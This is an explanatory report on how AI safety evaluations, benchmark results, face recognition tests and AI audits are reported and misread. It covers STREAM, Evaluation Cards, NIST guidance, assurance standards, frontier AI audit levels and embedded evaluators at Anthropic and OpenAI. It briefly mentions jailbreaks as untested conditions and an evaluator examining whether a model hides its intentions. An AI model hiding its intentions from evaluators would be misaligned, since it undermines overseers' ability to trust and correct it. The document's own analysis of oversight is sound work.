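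Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. This comparison considerably changes how Gemini's results are interpreted, although the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did. Reed and colleagues point out this mismatch, as the checklist requires.

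All three assessors had helped write STREAM. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment, but acknowledge that others could reasonably score some criteria differently. The three reports came out before STREAM did, so they can't show whether it has changed what developers publish. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was getting more detailed. To confirm that for 2026, someone would have to do the same line-by-line comparison with newer reports.

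Figures from 2026 suggest that large gaps in reporting remain, though these figures cover benchmarks of every kind. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that collects about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. Of the distinct results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the outside evaluators' records contained 17% of these settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

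Part of this gap may come from how the team collected the data. It used automatic converters and copied results from leaderboards, so its records may lack settings that the original documents reported. The same caution applies to its finding that the typical benchmark has only 10.7% of the recommended documentation (three of 28 items). The team had a descriptive card for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the typical benchmark has no card.

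### What later formats add

STREAM covers one area of risk and one kind of test, while NIST's guide AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks in general. NIST released the guide as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its own guidance on AI 800-2 and still linked to the draft. According to the trade site Executive Gov, the draft advises evaluators to make qualified claims, report uncertainty and avoid generalising too far from a benchmark. The network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results.

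*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives a shorter list of essentials. It asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and to describe the kind of use their test represents, such as making a request once or rewording it hundreds of times.

Audit Cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, record the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the computing power and data the assessors could use and who reviewed their work. These details matter most when assessors find no problems, because a week-long search with limited access is much weaker evidence that none exist than a three-month search with full access.

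Evaluation Cards add a comparison of results from different sources. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark. Of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 had scores that differed by more than the site's 5% threshold. However, the threshold ignores chance, and two runs of a 198-question test like GPQA-Diamond can easily differ by that much.

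None of these formats is enough for an uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with AI than without it. McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice on reporting these studies and recommend borrowing from the rules for clinical trials. In November NIST published a separate draft on uplift studies, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI. Comments on the draft are open until 22 February.

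### Rewriting "passed with 97%"

Suppose a developer announces: "Model X passed our safety evaluation with 97%." With invented details, a qualified version might read:

> On 3–5 November 2026, our staff sent Model X (version 2.1, public app, normal safeguards on) 312 plainly worded English requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, once each. Two experts read every reply and disagreed about whether 12 were refusals. Model X refused 291 of the other 300 requests, or 97% (95% confidence interval for similar requests: 94% to 98%). This meets the 95% target we set in October, but the true rate could be below it. If all 12 disputed replies count as failures, the rate is 93%. One of the nine replies that were not refusals was detailed enough to help an attacker. We did not test jailbreaks, long conversations or other languages. The result does not show that Model X lacks dangerous knowledge,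 that it is safe in other respects, or that it meets any legal requirement.

Each addition prevents a particular misunderstanding:

| Addition | What a reader might otherwise assume |
|---|---|
| System version | That the result also covers later versions, or the same model in a product without the app's safeguards |
| Estimand: the share of requests refused when sent once | That 97% is the share of dangers prevented, or that someone who keeps asking would do no better |
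| Interval | That the rate for similar requests is exactly 97%, and so safely above the target |
| Conditions | That the model would also refuse disguised requests, or requests in Swahili |
| Exclusions | That the developer counted every reply, when leaving out 12 could have raised the score by almost four points |
| Date | That the result is current, although developers can change an app's safeguards at any time |
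| What the result does not establish | That a model which refuses to help is unable to help, or that a regulator has approved it |

The word "passed" is a separate problem. The developer set its target before the test, which is good practice, but compared only the 97% with it. If the decision rule had required the whole interval to be above 95%, the same result would have failed.

The sentence about the one detailed reply may matter more than the percentage, because a single dangerous answer can do great harm. McCaslin and colleagues suggest reporting a model's highest score as well as its average for a similar reason.

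### Who should see the details

The most serious objection to full reporting is that it can help the wrong people. A list of successful jailbreaks is a set of instructions for attackers, and publishing questions risks contamination. ISED recommends deciding what to disclose according to the audience:

- The public gets enough to understand the result, such as the purpose, the method, the uncertainty and a general description of the questions.
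- Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, can also get sensitive material under suitable controls.
- The developer gets the detailed findings, including the weaknesses it needs to fix.

Evaluators who can't publish their questions can still describe how they wrote and checked them, and give harmless made-up examples. McCaslin and colleagues would also accept a real question with the name of the pathogen blacked out. A developer that withholds something a criterion requires can still get credit by showing it to an independent body and including that body's statement in its report.

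Such a statement is only as reliable as the independent body's access and judgement, which readers can't check. McCaslin and colleagues also let developers withhold details of proprietary methods. Protecting a trade secret is a weaker reason for secrecy than keeping a weapons recipe from the public, so developers should state which reason applies to each omission.

To limit contamination, ISED suggests publishing some of the questions and keeping the rest private. If a model does much better on the published ones, it has probably trained on them. How much to hold back is still in dispute. ISED argues that the private share must be large, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

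### Caveats that people read

The qualified version of the 97% claim is more than ten times as long as the original, and many people will not finish it. The policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed said they have little time to piece together technical details and need clear conclusions.

Evaluation Cards open with a plain-language summary of what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. The summary replaces a list of missing settings with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Readers who want the settings can switch to a research view. People interviewed about the cards mostly liked them, but the team has not yet systematically tested whether the cards help readers understand results better.

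Developers can do something similar by putting the most important caveat in the same sentence as the number, because people often quote that sentence alone. For Model X, the sentence could read, "In its developer's own test in November 2026, Model X 2.1 refused 97% of plainly worded weapons requests; the test did not include jailbreaks." The full version can follow for anyone who has to make a decision.

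### When the checklist becomes a score

People can also mistake a well-documented test for a good one. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe, since a developer could meet every criterion while reporting a badly flawed evaluation. A test of ten trivial questions could get full marks if the developer described it completely, just as a study of a poor medical test can satisfy every item in STARD.

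But STREAM's points make this mistake easier, because readers are tempted to add them up even though a missing human comparison usually matters more than a missing note on how the developer recruited its graders. Some requirements apply only when there is a problem to disclose, such as an important difference between the human test and the model's. McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders often can't tell when a developer has ignored one of these requirements, so a developer who hides a problem may score as well as one who discloses it.

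Reuel and colleagues avoid letter grades, pass marks and rankings, but they give each benchmark a completeness score between 0 and 1, which anyone could use to rank them. People may be more tempted to do this as more institutions use evaluation results. The Box Commons writes in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that evaluations increasingly inform credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance, and it asks NIST to consider readers without technical training.

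A list of the missing items is more useful to such readers than a total such as "11 of 20 criteria met", from which they learn almost nothing about the risk. An insurer who reads "no human comparison, and no test with the safeguards off" knows what to ask the developer for.

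## Test results and audit opinions taken for approval: face recognition and assurance reports

Companies also advertise tests and audits by outside bodies, which readers can mistake for approval by those bodies. NIST has tested hundreds of face recognition programs without approving any of them, but its results regularly appear in sales material. Accountants use fixed wording to tell readers how much checking they did before giving an opinion. AI auditors haven't yet agreed on similar wording, although six large AI companies have promised to hire an AI auditor by the end of December 2026.

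### What NIST's face tests measure

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000. The programme was long called the Face Recognition Vendor Test, until NIST renamed the main part the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Entry is free and open to developers anywhere. *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, Romine's 2020 testimony to Congress as head of NIST's information technology laboratory, describes two tasks. Verification compares two photos to check whether they show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone. Identification searches for one face among many. In both tasks the software can match two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two photos of the same person (a false negative).

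Patrick Grother, the NIST scientist who runs the tests, told the trade magazine GCN (2018) that a single percentage can't express an algorithm's accuracy. One reason is that the consequences of an error rate depend on the task. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. That is rare enough for unlocking a phone, but a search through photos of 12 million people would produce about 12 false matches.

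Error rates also differ between groups of people. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms on 18 million photos. In verification, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. They were higher for women than for men, and higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. An algorithm that wrongly matches one pair in 100,000 for one group could wrongly match one pair in 1,000 for another. False negative rates often differed by a factor of less than three. Romine stressed that algorithms vary. Some developed in Asia had no such gap in false positive rates between Asian and white faces, and some of the most accurate identification algorithms had similar false positive rates for the groups that differed most with other algorithms.

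An algorithm's rank depends on the photos used to test it, so a seller can truthfully quote whichever rank is best. According to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*, one algorithm ranked 131st, 146th, 178th and 181st in four categories of border and visa photos in January 2026.

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka explain that NIST runs each algorithm exactly as the developer submitted it and generally accepts a new version only every four months, partly to stop developers tuning their software to the test. These are good precautions, but they apply only to the submitted algorithm, which Romine notes is a prototype and may not be available as a finished product.

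The tests also don't measure what people do with a match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken face matches, as of March 2026. In one case, police held a woman who was eight months pregnant for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed the suspect was not pregnant. A more accurate algorithm might have avoided the false match, but an officer could also have caught it by watching the video.

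### Claims of approval

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) carries a disclaimer that naming a product does not imply that NIST recommends it or considers it the best available. Under a federal rule, printed in eCFR's *Use of results or reports*, the results NIST gives its testing and calibration customers apply only to the particular item tested, at the time of the test. Customers may not use the results to imply that NIST endorses a product or guarantees how it will perform later, and they may not refer to them in advertising meant to make people buy the product because of NIST's results.

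Face recognition companies still publicise their NIST rankings. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in most of the identification scenarios. It also reported a top-tier result for fairness in false positives, and told customers that they could therefore be sure of meeting even the strictest AI laws anywhere. The ranking is a test result, but the claim about meeting AI laws is a legal conclusion that NIST did not reach. Laws on face recognition can also govern who may run a search and for what purpose, and error rates don't show whether a customer obeys those rules.

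NIST's results contradicted the advertising of IntelliVision, a Californian company whose face recognition software went into home security systems. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company claimed that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had "zero gender or racial bias" and was trained on millions of faces. It had submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. None was among the 100 best by false negative rate as of December 2023, and their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The company had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those images.

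A rank outside the top 100 disproves the "one of the highest" claim, but it doesn't show that the software was bad, because many algorithms can have similar error rates. "Zero bias" is harder to test because the company didn't define it. An algorithm could have equal false negative rates for men and women but very unequal false positive rates. The FTC didn't need to define the term because it alleged that IntelliVision had no testing to support the claim. The company had also advertised that photos and videos could not fool its software, a claim that needed separate tests.

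Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reports that the settlement became final in January 2025. The FTC's proposed terms bar IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias without competent and reliable testing. Like the Workado order, the settlement does not certify the product.

US law on medical devices is stricter about the language of approval. Many devices reach the market through a premarket notification, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new device is "substantially equivalent" to certain devices already sold. If it is, the FDA "clears" it. The agency reserves "approval" for a more demanding route, usually for high-risk devices, in which the maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*,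 clearance "does not in any way denote official approval of the device", and anyone who gives that impression is misbranding it. *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022), by the law firm Goodwin, describes FDA warning letters to companies that gave that impression, including some that had only registered with the agency and listed their devices.

This rule applies even if the device works perfectly. With IntelliVision, the FTC had to compare the company's claims with evidence about its software. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator act against a company that used "government-tested" to mean "government-approved", without showing that its product was poor.

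NIST has tried to prevent the same confusion in the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), the programme of tests on hidden data that it launched in July. The programme started with results from a single model on three tests, which cover genomics, events in videos, and quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), and NIST plans to expand it to hundreds of tasks (NIST, 2026). NIST will publish each score with a measure of its uncertainty. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results are not endorsements and should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, though some generalisation may be possible once there are many more tests. Hidden data largely rules out contamination, but a model that does well on one hidden set of videos could still do badly on another.

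### Reasonable and limited assurance

NIST reports a measurement and leaves the reader to draw conclusions, whereas an accountant who gives assurance states a conclusion and must make clear how much work supports it. ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial statements, allows two levels of assurance.

Suppose a developer states that it tested all 60 model versions it released in a year for weapons risks before release.

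| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Interview staff, read the policy, look for inconsistencies and follow up anything suspicious | Also assess where errors are likely, test the company's controls, and compare test records with release logs |
| Remaining risk of a wrong conclusion | Higher, but low enough for the report to be useful | Low, but not zero |
| Conclusion | "Nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the statement is materially wrong | "In our opinion", the statement is correct in all material respects |

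The negative wording of limited assurance, "we found nothing wrong", is easy to misread because its value depends on how much the accountant checked. If the developer had skipped the tests for three of the 60 versions, an accountant who checked ten at random would miss all three 57% of the time, while one who checked 40 would miss all three only 3% of the time. ISAE 3000 doesn't set percentages like these, and accountants don't rely only on random samples. But the standard requires a limited assurance report to summarise the work done and to warn that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

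Both conclusions are about the developer's statement. Even with reasonable assurance that the company tested all 60 versions, a reader doesn't learn whether the tests were any good unless the criteria cover that too. Under ISAE 3000, an accountant shouldn't accept the work unless the criteria are suitable. Suitable criteria are, among other things, relevant, complete, neutral, and reliable enough for different accountants to apply consistently. "Tested before release" can probably meet these requirements if someone defines "tested", but "safe" would need a much longer definition.

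Accountants also use the word "qualified" differently from AI evaluators, for whom a qualified claim is good practice. An accountant gives a qualified conclusion when there is a problem, such as a significant error or missing evidence. A customer who sees "qualified opinion" on an assurance report should therefore ask what the problem was.

### SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Business customers of AI companies often ask for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created this type of report for companies that handle other companies' data. An independent accountant examines the company's controls, such as who can open customer files and how quickly departing employees lose access. Every SOC 2 report covers security. The company chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy, and processing integrity, which concerns whether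 a system processes data completely and accurately.

A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and results. Suppose the company promises to close departing employees' accounts within a day. If the accountant checks 25 departures and finds that two accounts were closed late, the report will list both. The accountant may still give a favourable opinion if, for instance, another control kept those employees out.

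A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion. Companies often advertise that they are "SOC 2 certified", but no authority declares that they have passed. The report can exclude some products, or suppliers such as the cloud company that runs the servers, and it can be written on the assumption that customers have their own controls. A badge on a website doesn't show these exclusions and assumptions. The full report is meant for customers and others who know enough to use it, and companies commonly make them sign a confidentiality agreement before they can read it. An AI company can also have excellent controls over its customers' data while its chatbot gives dangerous advice.

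Organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. For example, the organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, carry out internal audits and correct problems. A certification body checks that the organisation meets the requirements, usually on a three-year cycle with yearly visits in between.

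An ISO 42001 certificate covers a company's management system, not its models, so "our AI is ISO 42001 certified" is wrong in much the same way as calling a cleared medical device approved. The standard doesn't set a maximum rate of harmful answers or a minimum accuracy, so two companies with very different models can both be certified. The certificate can also cover only part of a company. Certification is still useful evidence, since a company with no procedure for handling incidents will probably handle them badly.

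### Four levels for AI audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence people should place in an audit's findings. The scale is made for audits of companies that develop the most capable models. They want auditors to use non-public information to check these companies' claims about safety and security, and to assess their practices against relevant standards.

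| Level | Status in January 2026 | Access and reliance on the company | What a reader may conclude from a favourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; proposed starting point for all such developers | The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides | A particular system has the stated properties, if the company's information is right |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading companies | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | The company manages its risks as described, though some trust in it is still necessary |
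| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | The auditor takes still less for granted, across systems, processes and risks | The same, with little need to trust the company |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | Enough evidence to detect deception | The company did not deceive the auditor about anything important |

A higher level means the findings are more reliable, not more favorable to the company. An auditor at AAL-4 could conclude with great confidence that a developer is reckless. A company that advertised "AAL-2" without the auditor's conclusion would be telling customers only how thorough the audit was.

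The length of an audit affects what the auditor can discover. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to a model, its software or its users can make a correct conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They recommend periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, reviews after major releases or incidents, and continuous automated monitoring. Each finding should state its assumptions and lapse when one of them no longer holds. This is stricter than the practice for SOC 2 reports, which cover a past period and leave readers to judge whether they still apply.

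The weakest part of the proposal is the boundary between levels. "More access" and "less reliance" are matters of degree, so two auditors could assign the same audit to different levels. Deception is also hard to rule out, because an auditor has to know what records a company would have if it were hiding something. Brundage and colleagues accept that the top two levels need research and trials.

### The auditors promised under the White House accord

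On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on safety standards that includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took its terms to mean that the companies should "police yourselves". The accord set no dates, but in December the six signatories agreed to some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

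- by 31 December, form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls
- by 31 January, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the other deadlines is also awkward, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor would presumably check. Some of the six companies already have safety policies that an auditor could use in the meantime. But if a company both writes the standards and chooses the auditor, a favourable report may show only that the company met undemanding standards.

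Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may perform an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and customers could mistake a narrow favourable finding for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter requirements for auditors would probably bring it business. Even so, comparing the kinds of work a company could commission shows that the objection is sound.

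| Work commissioned | Would a favourable report show that the safety controls work? |
|---|---|
| Limited assurance on the company's statement that its controls work | Weakly. The auditor found no sign that they don't |
| Reasonable assurance on the same statement | Yes, in the auditor's opinion, by the stated criteria |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report on security | Only for controls that protect systems and data |
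| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Indirectly. The company has a process for managing its controls |
| Tests by outside attackers | Only against the attacks they tried |

Saying that a control "works" can mean that it operated as designed or that it achieved its purpose. An accountant testing a control usually checks whether it operated as designed. Suppose a company designs a filter to scan every request for signs of weapons development, and the records show that it scanned every one. The filter operated as designed, but if it recognises only 70% of dangerous requests, it lets the other 30% through. Measuring that recognition rate requires the methods used to test detectors and graders, which few accountants are trained to use. Desai likewise argues that audits need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

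### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In its October update on independent evaluators, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees, and compared them to bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

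Such access goes well beyond what an outsider can test through a public chatbot and resembles AAL-2 more than AAL-1. But access is only one part of assurance. METR's redacted assessment of research speed at Anthropic was not an opinion against agreed criteria, so readers can't treat "about twice as fast" as equivalent to reasonable assurance. METR also did not certify that Anthropic was safe or had complied with its policy.

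The evaluators resemble bank examiners more in their access than in their authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator, which can demand documents and order a bank to change its practices, whereas the evaluators are there because the companies agreed to it. The scope of an evaluation also limits what readers can infer from a favourable report. If an evaluator at OpenAI examines only whether a model hides its intentions, a favourable report gives no information about the theft of model weights. A delay could matter too, because a conclusion may be out of date within weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues.

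### Whether auditors should give a yes or no

Many of the people who use these reports have to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a hospital should buy a system or whether a company is liable. A contract can require a finding that a system meets a named standard. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include auditing in their purchasing requirements and to require the leading developers to have explicit insurance for AI risks. Both requirements would be easier to enforce with a clear finding. Without one, each buyer has to interpret a long technical report, and most lack the expertise.

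Some users need a pass-or-fail verdict less than others. Insurers routinely set prices according to risk, so an estimated failure rate may help them more than a certificate. In American negligence cases, meeting an industry standard is usually evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive, so a court could weigh a certificate while lawyers still argued about whether the standard was good enough.

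The argument against giving a verdict on safety is that nobody yet knows how to reach one reliably. Cotra thinks the field has no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, which applies to auditors as much as to developers. NIST won't generalise from its hidden tests to new tasks, and Brundage and colleagues think half of their own scale is out of reach for now. They also fear that audits could become box-ticking. Once buyers accept a certificate, developers have less reason to pay for a harder test, and an early standard based on weak measurements could last for years.

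Certification firms gain if buyers insist on certificates, and specialist evaluators gain if judging AI takes rare expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists contributors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which are three of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, and from the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC). Being listed does not imply that a contributor's employer endorses the paper. Desai welcomes a joint product from the AICPA and AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with a certificate for AI agents and quarterly retests. The retests improve on a yearly check, but the buyer still needs to know which failures the certificate covers.

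When companies pay their own auditors, the conflict of interest is more direct, because an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards that the accord does not require. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also want auditors to be paid in other ways and overseen by a government-backed body.

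Auditors can already give a reasonable yes or no answer to some narrow questions. They can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, on the version it released, and reported all the results. They can also check whether anyone outside a named group had access to a model's weights during a given period, though the answer depends on the company's logs being complete. They can't yet give a reasonable yes or no on whether a model is safe, because people disagree about what would count as safe and the tests can't settle the question. A buyer who needs a verdict now could ask for several narrow ones, each with its criteria, level of assurance and expiry date, but would still have to decide whether together they are enough.
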